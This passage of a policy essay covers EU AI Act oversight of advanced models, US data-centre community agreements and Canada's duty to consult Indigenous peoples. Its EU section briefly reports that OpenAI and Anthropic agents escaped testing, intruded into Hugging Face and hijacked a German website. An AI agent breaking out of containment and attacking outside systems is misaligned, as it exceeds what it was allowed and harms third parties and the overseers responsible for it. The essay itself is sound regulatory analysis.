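By the day of release, the company must send the AI Office a report justifying its conclusion that the risks are acceptable. The report includes the test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version first.

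The company must then update the report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable, unless the model's abilities haven't changed or a stronger replacement is about to be released. It reviews the framework at least once a year, and sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable.

The deadline for a first report of a serious incident runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. It is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health or property. A cyberattack by a model therefore counts as a serious incident even if nobody is hurt, whereas California's officials decided that the Hugging Face intrusion fell below SB 53's threshold.

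### Where the regulator can object

Nearly all of these obligations concern process. Even the rule against proceeding with an unacceptable risk lets the company decide what is unacceptable, as the Seoul pledge does. The main difference from Seoul is that a regulator, backed by binding law, sees the company's reasoning. The AI Office can challenge a tier as too generous, ask for more samples, evaluate the model itself and demand safeguards.

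The AI Office does all this without the power to approve models. A company must have its framework in place at least two weeks before launch, but it can submit its report on the model as late as launch day, so any objections from the AI Office will usually come when people are already using the model.

The code does more than SB 53 to stop companies from weakening their promises. A signatory must record every change to its framework, with reasons, and the revised framework must still be at least "state of the art". Unlike California's attorney general, the AI Office could therefore argue that a weakened framework no longer meets the standard.

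That standard partly depends on the industry, though. The code defines "best practice" as what providers of the most advanced models accept as the best methods, and "state of the art" as research, governance and technology that go beyond those methods. If all the leading developers dropped a costly precaution in the same year, the AI Office would find it harder to insist on it. The reference to research reduces this dependence, because academics and outside evaluators can also advance the state of the art.

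### Article 5 and "nudifier" apps

Article 5 of the Act instead lists practices that nobody may engage in, such as building facial-recognition databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet. In 2026 legislators negotiated an addition to the list, a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make intimate images of real people without their consent. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* describes the ban as covering tools designed for that purpose, and the Hellenic Copyright Organization says the Act's new prohibitions take effect in December 2026.

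A ban like this clearly covers an app whose only function is to undress people in photographs. It is less clear whether it covers a general chatbot that can produce the same images but has many other uses. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into xAI's chatbot, Grok, over sexualised images of women and underage girls (Armangau and Mc Mahon, 2026, *Virkkunen warns X of ‘clear obligations’ amid EU investigation into Grok*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, relied on the duty of online platforms to restrict illegal content. A ban on tools designed to produce such images might not have applied to Grok.

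The code doesn't deal well with non-consensual intimate images either. It names them among the risks companies should consider, and xAI signed the safety chapter. But the code counts a risk as systemic only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and cheap, old software can undress a person in a photograph. A company that followed every step could therefore reasonably drop the risk from its list.

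The wording of the nudifier ban should last because it describes a harm rather than a technology. But a list of bans becomes incomplete as new harms appear, and legislators had to amend the Act to add this one. The code already requires companies to look for risks that nobody has listed, although its numbers and methods will need revision.

Violations of the ban are much easier to prove. An investigator can install the app, upload a photograph of a consenting colleague and look at the result. To show that a company failed to assess a hacking risk properly, the AI Office needs internal documents, access to the model and experts who can explain why the company's tests were inadequate.

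Banned practices also carry higher penalties, of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. These may be harder to collect, because a nudifier app may come from an anonymous developer outside Europe who can reopen under another name, while the companies with advanced models are few, rich and easy to find.

### Powers since August 2026

The general-purpose duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. During that time it planned to rely on "qualified alerts" from a panel of independent scientists (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*). Access to models depended on the companies' consent. In May 2026 the Commission was still pressing Anthropic for access to its Claude Mythos model, while OpenAI reportedly offered access to one of its own (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission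 access to new model*).

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to compel cooperation. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require measures to reduce risk and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far above the maximum under SB 53.

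Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can keep a model off the market. Under Article 93 of the Act, it may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told MLex (2026) that the Commission can only impose fines. This understates its formal powers, but he is right that the EU would struggle to block a model that stays available on the internet, and a rich company might prefer to pay the fine.

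The Commission sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies around the start of September, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. About ten companies with the most advanced models were asked about safety and about 20 were asked about copyright, Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission also sent guidance on carrying out external evaluations.

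### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, according to officials, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' intrusions before announcing them in July. OpenAI later sent an incident report about a separate case in which its agents had taken over a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about planned remedies.

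According to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office found the documents that the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European organisations and how the companies have changed their risk assessments since. It received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

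On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. The Commission has not fined either company. President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American firms, would probably object to a formal case.

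### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The companies' best defence is the Act's exemption for research, testing and development of models not yet on the market. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased and being tested. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had not intended to test its agents on a real company.

Officials have given more than one answer. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that one official told reporters the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the Act applies only after an escape, the company had no duty to assess and contain the risk when it could have prevented one, and that is the duty that matters most.

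The Commission also told MLex that internal use of a model, including this sort of testing, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Under that reading, the Act would cover precautions before an escape, but it could also cover a lot of ordinary laboratory work, which the exemption was meant to prevent. Bloomberg's sources suggested a third route, treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this, because it covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling it.

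The code helps the Commission here. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it, committing to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to isolate models to stop them from escaping. This makes it awkward for them to argue that testing was outside the regulator's authority. The code doesn't settle the legal question, though, because a voluntary code cannot extend the Act's scope.

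Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, thinks that case-by-case judgment gives companies too little legal certainty and that the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be broad. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk advocacy group, argues that an agent operating in the real world cannot fall into a "regulatory black hole". His position makes sense as policy, but a court could adopt it only if the text of the Act supported it.

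### Who drafted the code, and who accepted it

The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. The nine who ran the three working groups behind the safety chapter included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Over nine months they revised the text in response to comments from companies, civil society and other experts. Participants could comment through an online survey and in working groups. The Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also mentions workshops for providers, where companies met separately with the drafters.

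Participants in drafting the code had no veto. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) warned that feedback included at that stage might not appear in the final version. After the code was finished, a coalition of authors', musicians' and publishers' organisations complained that it did not address their main concerns despite their long involvement.

Even the chairs had limited influence over how the Commission would use their work. In a statement published with the final text, they said they had repeatedly told the AI Office that they were writing for about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. They also asked for regular revisions of the code, a reporting channel for whistleblowers and a much larger staff.

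The Commission has since opened a whistleblower channel. The chairs wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. Before August 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on safety, according to Agence Europe. Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people, which would bring the number working on safety to at most 78.

It is hard to say whether participation made the code more acceptable. Most of the leading Western developers signed, including several that compete fiercely, and they may have found the text easier to accept because they had helped to shape it. But they also had a practical reason to sign, since the duties would bind them anyway and the code was the cheapest way to show compliance. xAI signed only part of the code, which suggests that it judged the chapters by their content. Rights-holders, who took part throughout and had no compliance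 costs to save, rejected the result.

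## Agreements between data-centre builders and host communities

Authors and musicians who commented on the European code had little bargaining power, because the Commission could finish it without them. A town where a company wants to build may have more, because the developer may need land rezoned or a tax exemption and wants to avoid years in court with the neighbours. Some communities use this leverage to get a contract known as a community benefits agreement. Companies that build data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, now offer a range of similar deals.

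### Contracts and pledges

In a typical community benefits agreement, a developer promises a coalition of local groups benefits such as jobs for residents, minimum pay, affordable housing or money for parks. In return, the coalition promises to support the project, or at least not to fight it. A developer can also make a similar deal with a county or town, often in exchange for tax relief. Most of these contracts combine substantive rules, such as a promise that residents will fill a third of the jobs, with process obligations, such as a promise to advertise every job locally for two weeks before looking elsewhere.

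Whoever signed the contract can sue if the developer breaks it, but neighbours who didn't sign usually can't unless the contract gives them that right. They depend on the coalition or the county to act. A company pledge gives them less, because no one else is a party to it and the company can change it alone.

In 2001 the developer of an entertainment district beside the Staples Center arena in Los Angeles signed a well-known agreement with a coalition of community groups. It covered parks, affordable housing, local hiring and a goal that 70% of the jobs would pay a living wage. The city's redevelopment agency wrote the terms into its own contract with the developer, so a public body could enforce them. The developer is generally credited with keeping most of its promises.

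In 2005, the developer of the Atlantic Yards project in Brooklyn signed an agreement with eight groups that called for an independent monitor, paid for by the developer. The developer never hired one. Some of the groups relied on the developer for money and had little reason to complain. A separate contract with New York State set damages of $2,000 a month for each affordable flat still missing after May 2025. Hundreds were missing, but state officials held off collecting while they looked for someone to finish the project. In Brooklyn, those with the right to enforce the promises chose not to, but two cases are too few to show how often developers keep these agreements.

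### OpenAI's National Community Compact

OpenAI published its National Community Compact on 5 November 2026, two days after voters in ten states rejected data centres in local ballots. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company had been preparing the proposals since August.

Most of the compact concerns process. Infocom, a Greek technology publication, reports that OpenAI will write separate commitments for each new campus and ask residents for their views while the plans can still change. Residents will have a designated contact for as long as the site operates. OpenAI will publish its construction plans and independent noise studies before a site opens and every year afterwards. It will also report annually on hiring and publish each site's water and electricity use. It will avoid secrecy agreements with public officials, except to protect specific information such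 as security details and trade secrets.

OpenAI's main substantive promise is to pay the full cost of the electricity it uses and of the infrastructure needed to supply it. The company will also give financial guarantees before major spending begins. If a utility spent $500 million on power lines for a campus that OpenAI then cancelled, the guarantees should keep the cost off other customers' bills.

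Some of the other promises are weaker than they sound. OpenAI will "prioritise" cooling systems that use little water, but it doesn't promise to install them. It will set local hiring goals if the local workforce allows it, according to *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash* (Bass, 2026).

According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI pledges to pay electricity, infrastructure costs for future AI data centres*, the compact covers only future campuses that OpenAI itself owns and operates. It excludes the sites OpenAI (2025) announced in Texas, New Mexico and the Midwest that Oracle is developing, and others that OpenAI is building with SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor. OpenAI's *Stargate Community*, a pledge from January 2026, does promise those communities a local plan for every site in its Stargate building programme and says the company will pay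 its own way on energy. But they can't hold OpenAI to the compact's newer promises on secrecy or early consultation.

Residents near a covered site can't enforce those promises either, because the compact is voluntary. OpenAI seems to accept that this is not enough in the long run. Shapero reports in *OpenAI rebrands data centers as ‘compute campuses,’ unveils new framework* that, in a policy blueprint released the same day, OpenAI calls voluntary commitments an "important starting point" and asks governments for "clear rules". It recommends that governments granting tax breaks publish the terms, set measurable commitments and take the money back from developers that break them. This is good advice, and OpenAI could write the same terms into its own deals without waiting for a law.

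The promise to pay for power is the one most likely to become legally binding, because utility regulators already set the terms on which large customers connect. In Georgia, where OpenAI plans a campus in Effingham County, state Public Service Commission rules require it to pay for connecting the site, according to Data Centre Magazine's *OpenAI*. OpenAI has also promised the county $80 million in benefits and, Converge Digest reports, an independent annual audit of whether it delivers them. In July the company was still working out the site's "operating model", according to OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community*, so it isn't certain that the national compact will apply there.

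OpenAI's rivals have made similar pledges. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would cover electricity price increases caused by its operations, and Meta, Microsoft and Google have announced measures on energy and local jobs. In May, major technology companies, including OpenAI, signed a legally non-binding White House pledge to cover the costs of new data centres.

### Pike County, Ohio

The largest project planned for OpenAI's use appears to fall outside its compact. The site is a former uranium enrichment plant near Piketon, in one of Ohio's poorest counties. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build, own and operate the data centre and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years (OpenAI, 2026). In August, OpenAI made separate promises for the site, including a $40 million fund to match one from SB Energy and an annual report on hiring, water, energy and community investment. It is also planning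 an Ohio Community Compact to "turn these principles into specific, public measures".

Pike County is negotiating its own agreement with SB Energy. A non-binding term sheet sets out the main financial terms (Pike County, 2026).

| Payment | Amount | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payments in place of property tax | $1.5 billion | Each building gets a 15-year exemption; the total assumes 17 buildings |
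| Upfront investment | $300 million | A new port authority must exempt construction materials from sales tax; SB Energy pays in thirds as it finances buildings 1, 3 and 5 |
| Guaranteed sales tax | $1.5 billion to $2.25 billion | Conditions still under discussion |
| Annual payments to a community foundation | Not set | SB Energy has not agreed to them |
| Fund for the county's own costs | Up to $6 million | Covers documented costs that the project causes |

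The totals depend on how much SB Energy builds. It would owe $120 million in payments in place of property tax by September 2029, whether or not any building was running. The rest comes to about $5.4 million a year for each operating building, over 15 years. The county and its schools would share the full $1.5 billion with all 17 buildings operating, but about $526 million with five.

The sales tax guarantee is less certain than residents may have thought. *Pike County Residents Pack Waverly Meeting Over Data Center Term Sheet* (Tackett, 2026) reports that John Oberle, the county's lawyer, told them of a guaranteed minimum of $150 million a year. The term sheet gives a range starting at $100 million, which applies only once all 17 buildings are running.

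The county's procedure was hurried. Salley (2026), in *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*, reports that the commissioners approved the term sheet on 18 November, a few hours after it was finished. They had seen parts of it before but never the whole document. They held a public comment session six days later, with three minutes for each speaker. Residents raised contamination from the old plant, family illness, water and noise. "Nothing has been decided," Oberle told them, as quoted by Salley (2026), in *Do our lives not matter?*

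Oberle was right about the contract, because any final agreement must come back to the commissioners. Vina Colley, a former electrician at the plant who has campaigned about its contamination for decades, urged them to use their power over it before they sign. Oberle also said the county had sent out 28,000 postcards and that there had been 25 open houses. But officials had broken ground at the site in March, four months before the county's negotiations began, and OpenAI had announced its lease in August. Residents could still affect the price and the conditions, but they had little chance of stopping the project.

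It is also unclear whom the final contract will bind. The term sheet defines "the Company" to include tenants and future owners, which would cover OpenAI, but a definition does not normally bind a company that hasn't signed. The county would be safer if OpenAI signed as well as SB Energy. Otherwise, OpenAI's August promises on water and hiring may not be legally binding.

### A signed deal in North Carolina

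Stokes County, North Carolina, has got further than Pike County, and its terms are much more favourable to the developer. On 23 November its commissioners approved a 15-year agreement with Engineered Land Solutions, which wants to build a complex called Project Delta. According to WHQR's *Stokes County commissioners approve 15-year agreement for Project Delta* (2026), the company will repay certain legal fees and fund emergency services. The county exempts the project from future bans on new data centres and from certain new regulations, and must help defend it against legal challenges.

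The company also accepts extra environmental monitoring, which is a process obligation. If monitoring showed that the site was polluting a stream, the agreement might stop the county from applying a stricter limit to Project Delta. The agreement's binding substantive promises come largely from the public's side, and they restrict what future commissioners can do.

North Carolina's law on development agreements, which normally governs deals like this, requires an official to review the developer's compliance at least once a year. If the developer commits a serious breach and fails to fix it in a reasonable time, the county can change or end the agreement, but residents would have to persuade it to do so. It is too early to judge the agreement's results because the project still needs other approvals before construction can start.

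The Southern Environmental Law Center, which is suing Stokes County over its rezoning of the 1,800-acre site, said the 15-year agreement would "commit the county to help defend the developer's interests" against its own residents. Engineered Land Solutions calls it a common arrangement that benefits both sides, according to WHQR's *Stokes County weighs 15-year agreement for controversial data center project* (2026). A company investing a large sum has good reason to want stable rules, but a county that will have to judge whether the developer has broken the agreement shouldn't also be committed to taking the developer's side in court.

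Callaway County, Missouri, has no applicable zoning rules and can't stop the AI infrastructure company Crusoe from building there, so it is offering tax relief in return for substantive limits on water use and noise. KBIA's *'The wild, wild west'* (2026) reports that Crusoe has agreed to a closed-loop cooling system, which can use up to 70% less water than the cheaper alternative. Crusoe would pay up to 80% less tax than it would otherwise owe, but a commissioner expects the site to bring in more than $100 million a year, compared with the $65 million that the whole county collected last year.

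### The votes of 3 November 2026

Voters in ten states decided 41 local data-centre measures in the midterm elections. By CNBC's count, they sided against the industry on 40 of them, approving restrictions in some places and rejecting proposals to help developers in others. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Engadget's *OpenAI says it will protect local resources* cites a separate tally of 39 successful measures to restrict data centres.

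The governors' races may matter more. Gina Hinojosa won in Texas after calling for an immediate halt to new data centres, and Amy Acton won in Ohio after promising a "conditional moratorium". Local opposition had already disrupted at least 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the research group Data Center Watch.

### A fixed limit or a better process

The simplest explanation for the votes is that people don't want large data centres near them. About three-quarters of voters in an ABC News poll opposed new ones in their own communities, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Pledges To Pay Its Own Power Bills, Drop NDAs* (2026). A Bowling Green State University poll of likely Ohio voters also found 75% opposed. Conserve Ohio, a campaign group, wants to cap data centres at 25 megawatts each, and the Piketon project would need about 320 times as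 much, according to WCPO's *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*. If most opponents object to having any large data centre nearby, consultation won't satisfy them.

Another explanation is that residents distrust the way officials and developers make these deals. In Wilmington, Ohio, lawyers for neighbours who are suing say that more than a dozen officials signed secrecy agreements over an Amazon data centre, and that the city knew about the project for close to a year before the public did, according to WCPO's *'We don't want to live here anymore'*. In Union, also in Ohio, people came to an open house about a data centre that the mayor and the developer had already called a done deal. Some now want to recall their leaders, according to WHIO-TV's *City holds open house about plans to build data center* (2026).

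The ballots can't distinguish between these explanations, because someone who would accept a small data centre after an honest discussion and someone who would never accept any might both vote for a moratorium. A fair test would need a company that consulted openly before it chose a site, and Piketon isn't such a case. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Village in Southern Ohio Is Bucking the Data Center Backlash* (2026) presented the town in August as an exception to the opposition elsewhere, but worried residents packed the meeting in November, and the county's poverty and nuclear history also make it unusual.

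The wish for a limit probably explains more of the result than secrecy does, since the polls found large majorities against data centres among people who had mostly never dealt with a developer. Secrecy probably makes opponents angrier and turns some undecided people against the projects. The two complaints are connected, because officials often ask residents about a project's terms only after its arrival is settled. In Scioto County, next to Pike County, the commissioners stressed that they were voting on a tax abatement and not on whether a data centre would come, according to Scioto County Daily News' *Packed commission meeting highlights debate over proposed data center tax abatement*. A secrecy agreement prevented them from naming the company.

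Some opponents will bargain when they cannot stop a project. Jessica Slisz, who organises a volunteer group in Callaway County, originally wanted no data centre at all. Since the county cannot stop it, she now sees the agreement as a way to "stick our finger in there". OpenAI's compact would help people like her by involving them earlier and limiting secrecy. It does not include a promise to go elsewhere if a community says no, which many voters were asking for on 3 November.

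### Who signs for Ashville?

The developer EdgeConneX plans to build two data-centre buildings and an 800-megawatt gas plant to power them in Ashville, a village south of Columbus, Ohio. The village council made a deal with the company. Civic IQ's *Village of Ashville Resolution 06-2026 Development and Supply Agreement Term Summary* (2026) describes what appears to be the same agreement, approved in April, with up to $102 million for the village, the neighbouring township and the school district. On 3 November voters rejected the council's deal by 1,469 to 331.

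Sixteen days later the Ohio Power Siting Board, a state body, approved the gas plant anyway, according to Cleanview's *Ohio Regulators Just Approved a Data Center Gas Plant*. The plant's developer says it will still honour promises of $1 million for parks and $2.5 million for other village projects, Farm and Dairy's *Ohio approves two major natural gas power plants for data centers* reports. If the April summary does describe the rejected deal, the village could get the plant but only a small part of the money.

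That isn't certain. The plant still needs an air permit and a gas pipeline, and opponents say they will appeal. Acton will also appoint the heads of the state agencies that hold five of the board's seven voting seats. The April agreement included money for water and sewage works, so the project may still need the village's cooperation.

The council had authority to negotiate and the voters had authority to overrule it, but neither controlled the state permit. EdgeConneX therefore got a signature from a council that couldn't speak for the voters on the question they cared about most. A council could avoid some of this by making any deal conditional on a public vote, held before the developer relies on the deal. But voters in a village referendum can only accept or reject the whole package, and people in the township next door, who would also live with the plant's noise and fumes, would have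 no vote.

A neighbourhood group that signs a community benefits agreement can give up its own right to object, but not anyone else's. In Brooklyn, other residents sued over the Atlantic Yards development while eight groups were supporting it. A developer that deals only with the friendliest groups appears to have the community's consent but has very little protection from objections, so it has good reason to bargain with its opponents too. Some communities also have rights that no council can sign away. A dispute over an Alberta data centre, for example, involves Canada's duty to consult Indigenous peoples.

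Elected officials can also lose much of their claim to speak for a community while still in office. Stokes County's commissioners approved their 15-year deal two weeks before a new board was due to take over, and before a court had ruled on the rezoning the project depends on. Bertrand Bonnick, a resident, asked them why they couldn't wait. The outgoing board probably had the legal power to sign, but until 2041 the new board and its successors will have to keep promises they had no part in making.

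## Canada's duty to consult Indigenous peoples

Federal and provincial governments in Canada must consult Indigenous peoples before making decisions that might harm their rights, even when the government disputes that those rights exist. Courts can cancel a decision if the government did not consult properly, so the duty is binding. It is also a process obligation, because a government that has consulted properly may go ahead even if the people it consulted still object.

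The rights are often in dispute because land ownership is unsettled in much of Canada. Some First Nations, the largest of the country's three groups of Indigenous peoples, signed treaties with the Crown (the Canadian state), but most of those in British Columbia did not. Since 1982 the constitution has protected Indigenous rights, including title, a right to land that a people occupied before the British claimed it. Proving title can take decades, and in the meantime companies want to log and mine the land.

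### The Haida ruling

The Haida have claimed title to Haida Gwaii, a group of islands off British Columbia, for more than a century. In 1961 the province gave a forestry company the exclusive right to harvest trees on part of the islands. The province replaced that licence three times, and in 1999 it approved the licence's transfer to the timber company Weyerhaeuser. The Haida challenged the replacements and the transfer in court. In *Haida Nation v. British Columbia (Minister of Forests)* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the province had a legal duty to consult the Haida, but that Weyerhaeuser did not.

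The duty arises as soon as a government knows, or should know, that an Indigenous right may exist and is considering an action that could harm it. The claim must be credible, but the claimants don't have to prove it first. British Columbia had argued that it owed the Haida no such duty until they proved their title. The Court replied that by then they might find their land "changed and denuded". Loggers had already cleared large areas of the old-growth cedar that is central to Haida culture.

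How much consultation the government owes depends on the strength of the claim and the seriousness of the possible harm. The Supreme Court of Canada (2004) wrote that for a weak claim or a minor effect, the government may only have to give notice, disclose information and discuss any issues raised in response. A strong claim and a serious harm that money can't repair may call for "deep consultation". This can include a chance to make submissions, a formal role in decision-making, and written reasons showing how the people's concerns affected the decision. The government may also have to accommodate the claimants, which means changing its plans to avoid or reduce the harm.

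The Haida had a strong case. A lower court had found a "substantial probability" that they could prove a right to harvest old-growth cedar, and a "reasonable probability" that they could prove title to at least some of the land.

British Columbia also said it consulted the Haida before it issued each cutting permit. The Court thought this was too late, because planning under the main licence largely determined how much timber the company could cut each year. By then, the Haida could influence where the company cut but had little effect on the total. Residents of Pike County, Ohio, had a similar complaint about a comment session held after officials had broken ground.

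The Court also said that consultation carries "no duty to agree". The government must intend to address claimants' concerns and may have to change its proposal, but claimants get no veto while their claim is unproven. The government needs full consent only in some cases, even for rights that a court has already recognised. Claimants may bargain hard, but they may not take unreasonable positions just to stop the government from deciding.

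The duty to consult is a compromise between a veto and no duty at all, for claims that may take thirty years to resolve. A veto would give claimants much of what they might win before a court had decided whether they were entitled to it. With no duty, the government could use up the timber before a judge had ruled on who owned it. Consultation lets both sides keep their legal positions in the meantime, and the Haida could benefit from it without accepting the province's authority over the islands.

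Weyerhaeuser had no duty to consult because the duty comes from the Crown's claim of sovereignty over land that Indigenous peoples already held. The Court reasoned that this claim obliged the Crown to deal with them honourably. Governments may delegate parts of the consultation to a company, such as holding meetings or providing technical information, but they remain legally responsible for the result.

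The Court of Appeal had worried that the Haida would have no effective remedy unless Weyerhaeuser owed the duty as well. The Supreme Court pointed out that the province could change the company's permits and had recently passed a law taking back 20% of licensees' harvesting rights. Companies still have reason to care about consultation, since they can lose a permit if the government consults badly. They also remain liable under any contract they sign with an Indigenous nation.

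When an Indigenous nation challenges a decision, the judge asks whether the government made reasonable, though not necessarily perfect, efforts to consult. The judge reviews the process rather than the outcome.

### Trans Mountain, rejected in 2018 and upheld in 2020

The Trans Mountain expansion is a second oil pipeline alongside an existing one from Alberta to the coast near Vancouver. Cabinet approved it on 29 November 2016 on the recommendation of the National Energy Board, then the federal pipeline regulator. On 30 August 2018 the Federal Court of Appeal quashed the approval. Olszynski (2018) explains in *Federal Court of Appeal Quashes Trans Mountain Pipeline Approval* that one of the two grounds was that the Board had left the increase in tanker traffic out of its assessment.

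The other ground was inadequate consultation. The judges accepted that Canada had acted in good faith and chosen a suitable framework, according to DGW Law's *Case Brief*. Canada failed in the last phase, after the Board had reported, when officials were supposed to discuss First Nations' remaining concerns with them. Aird & Berlis' *Federal Court of Appeal quashes Cabinet approval of Trans Mountain pipeline expansion* says that officials only listened and recorded what they heard. Fasken (2018) adds that the talks needed someone with Cabinet's confidence who could discuss possible changes and flaws in the Board's findings.

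The government should have known better, because the same court had quashed the approval of another pipeline, Northern Gateway, two years earlier. OKT Law's *Tsleil-Waututh and TransMountain* (2018) calls Canada's approach in the two cases essentially the same.

Canada did not appeal. According to an article on the legal database vLex, the government sent the recommendations back to the Board so that it could take account of shipping, and appointed a retired Supreme Court judge, Frank Iacobucci, to oversee new talks with 117 Indigenous groups. This time officials could negotiate. Cabinet approved the pipeline again on 18 June 2019, less than ten months after the court's ruling, and added new binding conditions. The Coldwater First Nation, for example, was worried about the aquifer that supplies its drinking water. Under a new condition, Trans Mountain had to justify its route to the regulator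 using groundwater data from the area, according to Fasken's *Second round of consultation sufficient for Trans Mountain pipeline to proceed* (2020).

Coldwater and three other First Nations challenged the second approval and lost in February 2020. Torys' *Federal Court of Appeal upholds approval for the Trans Mountain Expansion Project* (2020) quotes the judges' view that the new consultation "was anything but a rubber-stamping exercise". The Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear an appeal in July 2020, and the expanded pipeline opened in 2024.

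The officials' powers, the assessment of shipping and the conditions all changed between the two approvals, but Cabinet still approved the project and the four nations still opposed it. Even Coldwater's condition was a process obligation, since it made the company defend its route without requiring it to choose another. The government had also bought the pipeline in 2018, after the owner, Kinder Morgan, threatened to abandon the expansion, so it was consulting First Nations about a project it would have lost money by rejecting.

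### The Peel Watershed and a process written into a treaty

In Yukon, in the far north-west, the parties wrote the steps into treaties themselves. In the 1990s several Yukon First Nations gave up their claims to title over most of their traditional territory. In return they received money, ownership of smaller areas and a role in planning how people would use the rest. The treaties lay down a procedure for each regional plan on public land:

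1. A commission, whose members both sides nominate, recommends a plan.
2. The Yukon government approves it, rejects it or proposes changes, and gives written reasons.
3. The commission reconsiders and issues a final recommended plan.
4. After consulting the First Nations, the government approves, rejects or modifies the final plan.

The Peel Watershed is a mostly roadless region of northern Yukon, nearly as large as Ireland. The commission recommended protecting about 80% of it. At the second step, the government asked for a more balanced plan with better access but did not detail the changes it wanted. The commission kept to its approach. The government then wrote its own plan, which opened about 71% of the region to mineral exploration, and adopted it in 2014.

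In *First Nation of Nacho Nyak Dun v. Yukon* (2017), the Supreme Court quashed the Yukon government's plan. The treaties allowed the government to "modify" the final version, and the government read that word as broadly as it could. The Court read it together with the earlier steps and held that, at the last step, the government could make only changes that were based on those it had proposed earlier or that responded to new circumstances. Otherwise, the government could go through years of planning and then replace the result with whatever it had wanted at the start.

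Yukon's Court of Appeal would have returned the parties to the second step, where the government could have set out its wishes properly. The Supreme Court refused, because that would have rewarded the government for failing to do so the first time. It sent the parties back to the fourth step, where the government had to consult the First Nations about the commission's final plan.

In 2019 the government and the First Nations signed a plan that protects about 83% of the watershed. The ruling was only part of the cause, because in 2016 voters had elected a party that had promised to accept the commission's plan. But the treaty procedure constrained the government far more than the duty to consult had constrained Cabinet over Trans Mountain. The government kept the final decision on public land, but it had agreed to a sequence of steps, and a judge could infer the purpose of each step from that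 sequence.

### What consultation is worth without a veto

Critics say that consultation without a right to refuse mainly helps the government. Naomi Sayers, a lawyer from the Garden River First Nation, made this case in *In its Trans Mountain ruling, court confirms Canada's veto over Indigenous peoples* (2020), written after the second Trans Mountain ruling. She argues that the judges confused consultation with consent. First Nations took part because they believed that the government would at least value their concerns, but the government still had the last word.

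Each consultation meeting adds to the record that the government later uses to defend its decision in court. A nation that stays away weakens its own legal case, so it has to help build that record whether or not it expects to change anything. According to Bennett Jones' *Federal Court of Appeal Dismisses Challenge to GIC Approval*, the Federal Court of Appeal said in 2020 that Indigenous peoples may oppose a project uncompromisingly but "cannot tactically use the consultation process" to try to veto it.

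The judges replied that consultation based on mutual respect "advances reconciliation regardless of the outcome". That isn't very persuasive coming from only one side of the relationship, and the four nations were entitled to disagree. The judges also relied on how many groups had accepted the project or stayed neutral. Law Times reports that Canada invited 129 Indigenous groups to take part and that more than 120 supported the project or did not oppose it. Canada did consult beyond its allies, but a group that thinks it can't stop a pipeline may reasonably drop its objection and ask for better terms, so the figure doesn't show how many would have consented if they had been free to refuse.

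The duty to consult sometimes changes a project's outcome by delaying it. After the Federal Court of Appeal quashed the Northern Gateway approval in 2016, Cabinet had to decide again. By then the government that had approved the pipeline had lost an election, and the new one rejected it that November, the same day it first approved Trans Mountain. First Nations could not have vetoed Northern Gateway, but the ruling gave the decision to a less sympathetic Cabinet. The duty gives much less protection against a government that is willing to wait, has money and still wants the project after consulting properly.

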